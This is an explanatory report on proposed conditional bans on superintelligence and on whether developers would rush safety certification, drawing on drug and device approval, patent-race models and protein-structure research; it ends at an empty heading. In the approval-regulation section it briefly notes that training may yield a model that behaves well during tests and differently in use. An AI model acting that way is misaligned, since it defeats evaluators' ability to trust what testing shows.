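# Incentives to be first to certify safety under a conditional development ban

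## What is a ban that ends when safety is shown?

A conditional ban is a prohibition that ends when a stated condition is met, which in this report is that the technology has been shown to be safe. Drug law works somewhat like this: a company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown a regulator, through trials, that the medicine is safe and effective. Since 2025, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed similar restrictions on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks. Such a ban would remove the reward for being first to build the technology, but it might create a reward for being first to prove it safe, and so a temptation to rush the proof. No published study seems to examine exactly this situation. The evidence comes from similar ones, such as drug approval, aircraft certification and patent races, and not all of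 it applies here.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists reach a broad consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff among the first to sign. The institute also released a US poll in which 64% of respondents wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

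The signatories ask that nobody lift the prohibition before both conditions hold, but they don't say whether it must be lifted afterwards. They name no body to decide when a consensus exists, no measure of buy-in, and no process for companies to apply for approval. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The first condition also requires a forecast, since scientists would have to agree that development *will* go safely before anyone has done the work.

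### What would end each restriction

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty based on the Statement's idea in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a little less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The coalition would also stop some research into better AI algorithms, because they would let a small run achieve as much as a large one.

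The proposed conditions for lifting the restrictions are tentative. They may include a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend) and an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence. They may also include strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add demands about unemployment or the concentration of power. Meeting these conditions could take decades.

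Under the treaty text, the agreement has unlimited duration, and amendments take effect only by consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either government could therefore keep the halt in force whatever the evidence showed. Scher and colleagues count this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the limits, and it probably is. But it also makes ending the halt a diplomatic decision, in which proof of safety is one consideration among several. A government could also withdraw on twelve months' notice, though it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

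The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in the US Congress on 23 September 2026, is harder to classify because it contains both a ban and a pause. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the ban on superintelligence as permanent, so even a developer who fully demonstrated safety would need Congress to change the law.

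Only the pause on "advanced AI" is temporary. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would cover systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. These conditions are administrative, so the pause could end without anyone showing that any particular system is safe. Sanders had proposed a comparable condition for ending a ban in March 2026, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to stop the construction of new data centers until Congress passes laws that protect the public from AI's dangers.

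The Sanders-Casar bill would require proof of safety after the pause, when a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the company would submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public release. The bill has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass Congress when the sponsors introduced it.

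Sources disagree about which AI systems count as superintelligence. Hardin defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the Statement, as thezvi reprints it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses "essentially all". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, sets a lower bar, covering any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also outlaw "precursor" traits, among them the capacity to deceive people or to modify its own functions. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. If that is right, part of the ban would apply to existing products, and their makers would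 be trying to show that they had removed a capability, which is a different task from showing that a new system is safe.

None of the three proposals quite contains a ban on superintelligence that ends with certification, meaning a formal finding by an authorised body that the safety condition has been met. The Statement has a condition but no certifier. The bill has a certifier, but only for systems short of superintelligence. The draft treaty has decision-makers but lets them choose the condition later. Anyone putting the Statement into law would have to add a certifier, and the model people most often suggest is drug regulation.

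### What approval regulation needs

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how far the US Food and Drug Administration's approval model could be applied to AI. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to carry out tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI does not meet this definition, because it required developers to report certain test results but gave no one the power to block a further step based on them.

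Testing combined with a veto makes firms test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than a firm would want for itself. A drug company also has good reason to keep a reputation for honesty, since it earns most from its newest products and expects to return to the regulator with the next one. This incentive to be honest looks weaker for superintelligence, because a developer that expected to make its fortune from a single approval would have much less to fear from a regulator's bad opinion later.

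For drugs, the arrangement depends on conditions that took decades to build. The first is an identifiable product. A molecule is the same in every patient, so a regulator can pool results from thousands of patients and draw conclusions about the next one. An AI model is much less stable. Its developer or a customer can train it further, or embed it in software that gives it new tools, and either change may alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell find no settled way to decide when an altered model becomes a new product that needs a new approval.

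A drug regulator also knows roughly what to look for. Researchers have long studied liver damage from medicines, and they can measure it and model statistically how often it occurs. With frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), it is unclear whether anyone can estimate the probability of the harms, and there may be some that nobody has imagined. Much AI testing is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests that banks underwent before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and red-teamers likewise tend to try what they have already thought of. Training may also produce a model that behaves well during tests and differently in use, a problem with no counterpart in pharmacology.

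The remaining conditions concern what the regulator can see. A company that tests a new drug on people in the United States must first register it with the FDA, and hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians all observe parts of the process. Selling an unregistered drug in secret is also difficult, because insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments. AI developers have no comparable outside observers. They guard information about their models and may not fully document their internal tests. Oversight is easier for frontier training runs because they use so much computing power that a data center's owner could notice one, and their expense keeps the number of developers small. This may change, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues.

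The drug system is imperfect. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments they had made to carry out further studies. They also suggest that better testing, closer oversight or changes in the industry might fill the gaps on the AI side. Under a conditional ban, however, most of those gaps would need to be filled by the day the certifier received its first application.

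### Building and selling

A drug company may make an unapproved medicine but may not sell it. The company gathers evidence by testing the drug itself, first in animals, then for basic toxicity in a small number of people, then for safety and effectiveness in patients. If the drug fails, it does little harm sitting on a shelf.

The Statement, the draft treaty and the Sanders-Casar ban all apply to development because a trained model can do damage before anyone sells it. Thieves can copy it, and its developer can run it internally. Carpenter and Ezell accept that this raises the question of whether large training runs should need approval, well before release. Scher and colleagues go further and want development to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to police every use of it.

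Under a development ban, a certifier can't examine the system it is supposed to certify, because nobody may legally build it. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer limits based on what a system can do, but settled for limits on computation because nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before training. A certifier would face the same problem, since it would have to decide whether to approve a banned system using evidence from systems that are allowed.

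This problem has partial solutions. An applicant could use evidence from weaker models to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument would then depend on the disputed assumption that what held for the weaker models still holds for the stronger one. A government could also approve development in steps, as the Sanders-Casar bill would do for advanced AI by requiring a plan before development and approval before release. Or it could license dangerous experiments under supervision. Under the draft treaty, a technical body may permit particular activities, including safety evaluations, and may let training for them exceed the limit, subject to a veto by either the United States or China. Each exception yields better evidence but also brings its holder closer to the forbidden system, and an applicant might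 want it for that reason alone.

### Who benefits, and which mistakes matter

A convincing demonstration of safety could end the ban for every developer (general lifting) or only for the developer that produced it (an individual licence). General lifting is the most natural reading of the Statement, since a scientific consensus belongs to no company. Drug approvals and charters under the Sanders-Casar bill work like individual licences. The choice affects who would pay for the demonstration. Under general lifting, a developer that pays for it also frees its rivals, so it might prefer to let one of them go first. Under an individual licence, it may be the only developer allowed to proceed for a time.

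Whether the ban lifts for every developer or only for the one that met the condition also affects safety. Proof that one company's system is controllable is weak evidence about a competitor's, so lifting the ban for everyone makes sense only if the proof covers a method that others can reliably copy. The single monitored project suggested in the draft treaty would avoid much of this difficulty, because there would be no other developer to release from the ban.

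A certifier can approve something unsafe (a false approval), or it can reject or delay something safe (a false rejection), which deprives people of its benefits. For any given quality of testing, requiring stronger evidence means fewer false approvals but more false rejections. In medicine, a false approval is usually correctable, because the FDA can change a drug's label or take it off the market. Scher and colleagues think that a misaligned superintelligence would allow no correction, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Those views support a standard of evidence far higher than drug law's. The researchers also concede that their proposed halt would forgo useful AI. Carpenter and Ezell caution that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

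Wherever the safety standard is set, it may not hold up once developers apply for certification. Developers may race to be certified first and cut short the tests on which certification depends. They may capture the certifier, so that it serves the companies it is supposed to judge. Even an honest certifier may relax its standard under pressure if the consequences of refusing become too serious.

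## What does the first applicant to be certified gain?

How much a developer gains from being certified first depends mainly on who may develop afterwards. Two small games show why. In both, two firms each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to produce a safety demonstration that costs 30 and always succeeds. The figures are illustrative, and only their relative size matters.

Suppose that under general lifting, the end of the ban is worth 50 to each firm, whoever paid for the proof. Suppose also that under individual licences, the first licence is worth 100 and the second 40, and each firm is equally likely to come first if both apply. The table shows one firm's gain after subtracting the cost of any proof it pays for.

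| Who proves safety | General lifting | Individual licences |
|---|---|---|
| Only this firm | 20 | 70 |
| Both firms | 20 | 40 on average |
| Only its rival | 50 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Under general lifting, each firm wants the other to pay for proving safety. A firm that proves safety gets 20 for certain, while a firm that waits gets 50 if its rival proves it and nothing otherwise. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, in which one firm proves safety and the other waits. When nothing settles which firm will prove safety, there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each firm does so with probability 0.4. Waiting then yields 50 × 0.4 = 20 on average, the same as proving safety, so each firm is indifferent.

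Each firm then chooses not to prove safety with probability 0.6, so neither does 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), even though a proof would cost 30 and ending the ban would be worth 100 to the two firms together. Both pay for the same proof 16% of the time. Adding firms makes it more likely that no firm proves safety. With five firms, each proves it with a probability of about 0.12, and none does 53% of the time.

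Real firms could try again the following year, so the result would more likely be a delay than a permanent ban. They might also agree to split the bill, which would leave each with 35. Or one firm might have so much more to gain that it would pay alone. If ending the ban were worth 90 to one firm and 10 to the other, the second would never spend 30, and the first would know that it had to pay the full amount itself.

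Individual licences reverse the incentive. A firm does better to apply whatever its rival does, since even if it is sure to come second, it gains 40 at a cost of 30. So both apply, and they race for the first-mover prize, the extra 60 that first place is worth over second. A firm with an even chance of coming first would pay up to 30 for a head start that guaranteed first place, and its rival would pay up to 30 to avoid falling behind. If both spend that much, their chances are even again and each can expect to keep only 10. Acting earlier than one otherwise would to stop a rival from acting first is called preemption, and it is also central to economists' models of patent races.

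In both games, a firm wants to go first if the first-mover prize is larger than the extra cost of going first. Under general lifting, the prize is zero and the extra cost is 30, because the second firm pays nothing. Under individual licences, the prize is 60 and there is no extra cost, because both firms pay the same.

Real cases could be less clear-cut. A developer that proved its method safe might understand it better than its rivals and start months ahead of them. If that lead were worth more than 30, firms would race even under general lifting. Under individual licensing, a firm might wait if reusing most of a pioneer's proof would save it enough. Medicine offers evidence on the size of both the prize and the extra cost.

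### A prize for filing first

American generic-drug law explicitly rewards the first company to challenge a brand-name drug's patents. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company may copy an approved brand-name drug without repeating the original's expensive trials if the copy has the same active ingredients and is biologically equivalent. If patents still cover the drug, the company can challenge them by declaring that they are invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe them. This often leads to a lawsuit, and the FDA then usually has to withhold approval for 30 months. To encourage such challenges, Congress gave the first company to file a challenge a 180-day period in which no later challenger may sell a copy.

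The exclusivity is valuable because the price of a generic drug falls as more manufacturers enter. The exclusivity may be worth several hundred million dollars, according to an estimate quoted in the US Supreme Court's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). The generic industry's trade association said in 2006 that most of the potential profit from a generic drug comes in the six months of exclusivity.

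Until 1998, the FDA granted 180-day exclusivity only if the first challenger was sued over the patent and won, and only three applicants had qualified in 14 years. After two appeals court decisions, filing first was enough. By July 2003, more than 60 applications had received the exclusivity, according to the FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003) (an ANDA is a generic-drug application). Part of this rise came simply from the easier condition, but companies also went to great lengths to be first.

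The law often sets the earliest day anyone may file a challenge, for example four years into a new drug's five-year period of protection. Several companies would have their applications ready for that day, so they could compete only for a place in line. Applicants or their representatives queued outside an FDA building, and some camped there for more than three weeks. The property owners eventually banned the queues because they were worried about safety and liability.

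The FDA responded in 2003 by counting everyone who filed on the first day as a first applicant. All of them could share the exclusivity, but a company that filed a day late still got no share. The 180 days began for the whole group as soon as one of them started selling, so a company approved later got only the days that remained. The agency preferred this to a lottery, which it considered too random, and to disputes over video evidence of who had arrived first. It saw "no public health reason" to reward a lead of minutes or seconds. Congress put the same-day rule into the statute that year, as Lietzan and Post explain in *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (2016).

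An application could also qualify as first before it was fit for approval. It had to be complete enough for the FDA to review, but the agency accepted in 1994 that the evidence in such an application might later prove inadequate. Some people complained that companies were filing applications before they were ready and fixing them later. The FDA had decided in 1992 to stop accepting applications without complete data on equivalence, and it rejected the complaint. Congress still added a penalty in 2003, under which a first applicant generally loses its exclusivity if it fails to obtain tentative approval within 30 months. The penalty suggests that legislators took the problem seriously, though it doesn't show how common premature filing was.

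The first company to file doesn't have to start selling its drug. Watson Pharmaceuticals, later renamed Actavis, was the first to challenge a patent on the brand-name drug AndroGel, in 2003, and the FDA later approved its copy. In 2006 Actavis settled with Solvay, which owned the brand, and agreed to stay off the market until August 2015. Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. The companies said the money was for other services, while the Federal Trade Commission alleged that Solvay was paying for the delay. The Supreme Court left that dispute to the lower courts but held that such settlements can violate antitrust law.

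Under a conditional ban, a first licence that kept other developers out could have the same effect. Even a company with no immediate plan to use the licence would benefit from holding it, because rivals might pay the company not to use it.

In other respects, the generic-drug race is a poor guide. Generic-drug applicants copy a medicine that the FDA has already found safe, and they know what to submit and often on what day. A developer of superintelligence would first have to invent a way to prove that its system is safe. Something like the queue could still form if a certifier began accepting applications on a set date. For example, the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would end once a new federal department had staff and rules, and companies with plans ready could apply for charters immediately.

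Applicants might hurry even if the first charter brought no legal exclusivity. Yan (2018), in *Order of Entry Effect and Effects of Drug Relabeling*, found that the first drug in a market had a share about 23 percentage points higher than its followers' over its first five years. Followers that arrived within two years reduced this advantage, and later ones did worse the longer they took.

### What the pioneer pays

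With medical devices, the added disadvantage of going first is a longer wait. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Stern found that the first device of its kind spent 34% longer in FDA review than later ones, or 7.2 months more. An earlier version of the study, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 high-risk devices, including pacemakers and breast implants, that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007 and that the FDA approved.

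The FDA groups such devices by design and function into product codes, and the data contain 249 of these codes. Stern compared the first device in each code with the next one submitted after the pioneer's approval, adjusting for the company and its experience with the FDA, the medical specialty, the year, and whether the device had priority review. The pioneer bore almost all of the delay, and order of entry made no significant difference among later entrants.

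The data provide little evidence that first devices take longer because reviewers need time to understand new technology. The FDA sometimes creates a new code for a modified design, as it did with implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms. A device can therefore be first in its code while using technology that reviewers already know. Across eight types of heart device, the first device in a code took five to seven months longer even when the FDA had already approved the same type of technology. Being the first to use a type of technology added no detectable delay.

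Whether anyone has worked out how to judge an application seems to matter more. Companies first applied to sell drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold an artery open, in 2002. The FDA published its criteria for them only in 2008, after approving four. Stern looked at nine product codes for heart devices for which the FDA had issued such guidance, and estimated that approval times were about six months, or 41%, shorter afterward. The estimate is fragile, because companies submitted only 15 of the devices after the guidance appeared. The FDA also chose which devices to write guidance for, and may have picked those it had already learned to judge. Still, the estimate fits the idea that a pioneer and its reviewers work out what evidence is needed, and that followers then use what they worked out.

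If so, a company has reason to want a rival's pioneering application to succeed. Stern found a hint of this in the votes of the outside experts who advise the FDA. Experts with financial ties to industry were about 18% more likely to vote for a new device, and the pattern came from those with ties to the applicant's competitors. They may have voted yes to make it easier for those competitors to get a later product approved. But people who are optimistic about medical technology might also be more likely both to work with industry and to vote yes, and Stern calls the analysis preliminary.

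Going first can still be worthwhile despite the delay. Stern estimates that the delay costs at least $6.7 million, or about 7% of the average $94 million it takes to bring a high-risk device to market. The pioneer can then expect to be alone on the market for an average of 3.8 years. Companies with less money seem more inclined to wait. Among makers of heart devices, small private firms without a large parent accounted for 7% to 17% of pioneers, depending on the definition, and 14% to 23% of followers, though the difference is statistically weak.

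### Why regulators may favour early applicants

For drugs, the pattern is reversed. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues, 2010) analyzes 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. The more drugs had already entered a market, the longer the next one took to be approved. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of entry order added 3.6 months. According to Stern, the gap between the first drug and the second was only about a week, so the main effect is to slow latecomers. In a separate analysis of 693 drugs, Stern found that each later place in the order added about 2% to the approval time.

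One possible explanation is capture, meaning that established companies have won the regulator over. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that the pattern can arise even when companies have no political influence. In the model, the regulator learns how dangerous a drug is as trial results come in. Approving a dangerous drug would damage the regulator's reputation, and approval is hard to reverse, so waiting for more information has value. The regulator approves a drug only when the benefit exceeds both the expected damage and the value of waiting. Organised patients put political pressure on the regulator to approve quickly, especially when they have no treatment. Once one drug is available, the pressure eases and the regulator can study the next one for longer, even if that drug is better.

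The 2010 data fit this account better than they fit capture, because the effect of entry order depended heavily on the disease and hardly at all on the company. Dealing with the regulator early may bring a further advantage. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (2004), found that large companies got faster approvals partly because the FDA knew them from earlier submissions.

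Stern attributes the contrast to the fact that the contents of a drug application are well defined, whereas devices differ so much that the FDA often can't say in advance what evidence it will want. An application to build superintelligence would resemble one for a new device in this respect, because there is no settled view of what a convincing safety case would contain. If many people hoped for cures or wealth from the technology, the application might also attract the kind of demand that speeds up the approval of early drugs. The certifier would then face the most pressure over the first application, which it would also be least prepared to judge.

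### When firms race, wait or do both

Firms are most likely to race when certification frees only the successful applicant from the ban, or at least gives it a valuable lead, and when they already know what evidence the certifier requires. They are more likely to wait when one firm's proof frees everyone, when followers can copy it cheaply, or when the first applicant has to spend years establishing what counts as proof. Waiting is less likely if one developer expects to gain enough to justify funding all the work itself.

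A firm may also wait and then race. Suppose that in the licence game the first applicant had to spend an extra 70 to establish the standard of evidence. Going first would then yield nothing (100 − 30 − 70) and going second would yield 10, so each firm would rather go second. If the certifier published its criteria, the extra 70 would disappear, going first would yield 60 more than going second, and both firms would start to race.

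Companies are likely to do the opposite, racing and then waiting, when the reward goes to the first to file, as with generic drugs. Once a company has secured its place, it may take its time unless it faces a deadline. The law can instead reward the first to win approval. FDA guidance on competitive generic therapies, a category for drugs with too little generic competition, describes a separate 180-day exclusivity for certain applicants who are approved first. This gives a company less reason to file an unfinished application, but more reason to hurry through all the work that approval requires.

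Developers would probably wait under the Statement on Superintelligence, because the scientific consensus it calls for would benefit all of them. The Sanders-Casar bill would be more likely to produce a race for charters, since the new department would have to set its rules before the pause could end. Stern recommends that regulators publish their criteria early to speed up innovation. Under a conditional ban, publishing early would also remove one of the main reasons for developers to wait.

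## Does racing make applicants test less?

A developer racing for certification can save time by spending more on the same work or by doing less of it. The classic economic models of patent races deal only with spending. In Loury's *Market structure and innovation* (1979), several identical firms each pay upfront for a chance to make the same invention, and the first to succeed takes the prize. A firm's spending sets its hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it hasn't already. In Lee and Wilde's reformulation (1980), published under the same title, firms pay as they go until one of them wins.

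Suppose the prize is worth V, and a firm has a hazard rate of h, research costs of c a month, and a discount rate of r. If it works alone, its expected gain is (hV − c)/(r + h). The numerator is the expected profit from one month of research. Dividing by r + h adds up the profit from all future months, with later months counting for less because of discounting and because the firm is more likely to have already won. Against a rival with the same hazard rate, the expected gain falls to (hV − c)/(r + 2h), because the rival's success would also end the race.

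Rivalry makes speed more valuable. A firm working alone loses little by waiting, since the prize will still be there next month. A firm with a rival may lose the prize in the meantime, so it spends more to finish soon. For example, suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 1% a month, and a monthly success chance of h costs 500h² a month. A lone firm does best with a 3.6% chance of success each month, which costs 0.64 a month and gives an expected gain of 64. Two competing firms each choose a 7% chance, which costs each of them 2.4 a month and gives each an expected gain of 30. Each works about twice as fast as the lone firm for almost four times the monthly cost, and their combined expected gain is slightly lower than the lone firm's.

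The effect can reverse if firms pay everything up front, because another rival then reduces each firm's chance of the prize without reducing its costs. But a more general result suggests that competition makes firms hurry. In *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer 2026), each firm can choose any probability distribution of finishing times, at a cost. Competing firms finish earlier than a planner acting for all of them would choose. The planner cares only about how much sooner the breakthrough comes, while each firm also wants to take the prize from the others.

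How hard firms race depends on how close they are. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues first model a race in which experience makes success more likely and two firms would lose money if both raced to the end. The firm that started second drops out immediately, even if it is only slightly behind, because it can never catch up. If the work has two stages, the follower may stay in because a lucky early breakthrough could put it ahead.

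A follower may also stay in if firms see each other's progress only after a delay. In a third version of the race, a firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than double the cost. Firms that are level near the finish both take two steps. A firm that is two steps behind gives up, and the leader slows to one step per period. Christopher Harris and John Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), found that leaders work harder than followers and that both work harder as the gap closes.

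If this carries over to certification, a developer with a clear lead could take the time to test carefully. The pressure to test less would be greatest on developers that are level or can't tell who is ahead. Slow results might also interrupt the race. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026) found in *Racing with a rearview mirror* that when outcomes arrive after a long enough delay, competitors alternate between investing and pausing.

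### When to stop testing

A developer seeking certification may not know whether its system is safe, whereas a firm in a patent race knows when it has succeeded. Each month the developer spends testing gives a rival another month to get ahead.

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 20% chance that its product has a flaw. A month of testing costs 1 and finds an existing flaw with probability 0.25, while a sound product always passes. If the firm wins certification for a flawed product, it loses 100. Assume for now that the certifier approves whatever the firm submits, so the firm alone decides how much to test.

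After each clean month, the firm only needs to compare the value of one more month of testing with its cost, because each clean result makes a flaw less likely and the next test less valuable. The first month has a 5% chance (0.20 × 0.25) of saving the firm 100, so it is worth 5. If the firm finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 15.8%, and a second month is worth 3.9. A firm with no rivals continues until the chance of a flaw is below 4%, when another month would be worth less than the 1 it costs. This takes seven months and leaves a 3% chance of a flaw.

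If the firm also has a rival with a 5% chance each month of winning certification first, and losing first place costs 60, the same as the first-mover prize in the earlier licence game, then a month of testing costs 4. The tests account for 1 and the risk of falling behind for 3 (0.05 × 60). The first month is still worth it, but the second month's benefit of 3.9 is slightly less than its cost. The firm therefore applies after one month, with a 16% chance of a flaw.

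| Monthly chance that the rival wins | Months of testing | Remaining chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 3% |
| 1% | 5 | 6% |
| 3% | 3 | 10% |
| 5% | 1 | 16% |
| 7% | 0 | 20% |

Cheaper testing would help only to a limited extent. If tests were free, the firm facing a 5% risk would test for three months instead of one, but it wouldn't test at all if the monthly risk were above 8.3%.

The loss of 100 includes only what the firm itself would suffer. If a flaw could also harm the public, even seven months might be much too short. If a rival's flawed product could harm this firm too, winning the race would no longer protect it, which might make both firms more careful.

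### When both firms are deciding

The example fixes the rival's speed, although the rival would be making the same calculation. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (Bai 2022) models both rivals' decisions. Two firms can each launch a product, drop it, or pay for more tests. The product is either good for both firms or bad for both. Testing may produce proof either way, but proof of a bad product tends to arrive sooner, so a firm that has found no proof grows more confident that the product is good. The first firm to launch earns more, and neither firm can undo a launch or see what the other is doing.

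A lone firm would test until its confidence reached a fixed level and then launch. But if a firm has a rival and its launch date is predictable, the rival could launch just before it. In the equilibrium with testing, each firm therefore tests for a while and then stops at a random time.

Bai finds that firms that are confident from the start may not test at all, even when testing is free, because a firm that waits may still lose first place. In Bai's illustration, a good product earns 1 for the first firm to launch, 0.3 for the second, and 0.5 each if they launch together. A bad product costs a firm 1 if it launches first and 1.5 if both launch together.

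Suppose both firms are 90% sure that the product is good, and free tests would eventually show whether it is. If the rival launches now, a firm that also launches expects to gain 0.30 (0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1.5), while one that waits for certainty expects 0.27 (0.9 × 0.3). If the rival waits, a firm that launches now expects even more, 0.80. So both launch without testing. If both waited for the results, each would expect about 0.59, because each would come first half the time. Both firms would gain from an agreement to test, but each would be tempted to break it.

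Bai also claims that firms that are only moderately confident might test, but that in another equilibrium each chooses at random between launching and quitting without testing, even if tests are free. This seems doubtful, because each firm expects to gain nothing from that gamble. It could instead wait for free proof and launch only a good product, which is profitable even for the firm that comes second. The case for untested launches is much stronger when firms are confident.

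More competitors make testing harder to sustain. In Bai's extension to many firms, they can all begin by testing in equilibrium only if their confidence that the product is good is below a threshold. With the payoffs above, the test speeds from the same illustration and almost free tests, the threshold is 66% for two firms and 32% for five. It falls towards zero as more firms join, unless the advantage of being first also shrinks. Firms may be more cautious if coming second is worse than not launching. In that case, Bai finds an equilibrium in which they test for a limited time and drop the product if they haven't proved it good.

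Secrecy can also make firms more careful. In *Negative Results in Science*, by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, a firm about to go first must consider whether its rival is holding back because the rival has privately found a problem. Firms therefore gather more evidence and invest later when results are more likely to be private. The crucial difference from Bai's model is that a firm can see when its rival has invested. This model may be the closer match to certification, since applications would probably be public while failed tests might stay secret. But the firms in the model are all judging the same project. If developers had different designs, a developer would learn little about the safety of its own system from a rival's delay.

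### Evidence from protein structures

Scientists who race to publish face a similar choice. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models researchers who have had a breakthrough and must decide how long to develop it before announcing it. Waiting improves the work but risks losing the credit. In the model, more efficient researchers wait longer than their rivals.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, looked for this kind of rushing in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive calculates or checks objective measures of quality, such as how finely the X-ray data resolve the protein and how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientists set aside when building it. It also records when the scientists collected their data and when they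 deposited the structure, which shows how long much of the work took.

Scientists rush because they fear competition, but the archive doesn't record that fear, so Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure would have looked beforehand. They did this by predicting its citations from the type of protein, the organism it came from, the number of earlier papers about it and other facts. Their sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th.

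Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to complete the more important structures. Researchers finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, but the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. This difference is enough to matter in practice, because about 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of a suggested minimum resolution for designing drugs.

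Important proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for their size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but some difficulties weren't measured. Structural-genomics groups provide a better check, because their publicly funded scientists aim to map a wide range of proteins and care less about publishing first. These groups took slightly longer over important structures, and the quality of their work fell less than other scientists' did. If unmeasured difficulty affects both groups equally, the difference between them is the effect of competition, which amounts to more than four months less working time and a 0.4 standard deviation drop in quality. Hill and Stein think the drop may be larger, since the genomics groups may also feel some competition.

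They also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields. Scientists who were led to expect more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Their answers were about imagined projects, but the experiment varied the expected competition at random, which isn't possible with the archive data.

The prize for publishing first is fairly modest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that scientists who lost these races received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. The first licence to develop superintelligence could be worth far more, so applicants might be much more tempted to cut corners on testing.

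Unlike structural biologists, who decide for themselves when their work is good enough, a developer under a conditional ban would have to convince a certifier. Mistakes in structural biology are also easier to repair than a false approval of superintelligence, which might leave nobody able to repeat the work. Later teams of biologists recovered most of the lost quality, although their repeat work has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

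### The 2020 vaccine race

The race for a Covid-19 vaccine shows that how much testing applicants do before approval depends heavily on the certifier. In August 2020 Russia's health ministry registered Sputnik V, a vaccine from a state research institute, before the large trial needed to show how well it worked. President Vladimir Putin announced it as the world's first registered Covid-19 vaccine. The trial later produced good results.

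In September 2020 the heads of nine American and European vaccine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to apply for approval of their Covid-19 vaccines only after a large trial had shown them to be safe and effective. The next month, the FDA asked companies seeking emergency authorisation to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the final dose. Companies couldn't gain time by shortening this follow-up, but they could still do so by recruiting volunteers faster or by manufacturing doses before they had results, and several did.

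The pledge may have mattered less than the FDA's requirement, since the companies promised roughly what the agency would have demanded anyway. They also had a commercial reason to make the pledge, because many people might have refused a vaccine that looked rushed. Developers of superintelligence might have less reason to reassure the public if they made most of their profit by using the system themselves.

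### What changes when the certifier sees every test

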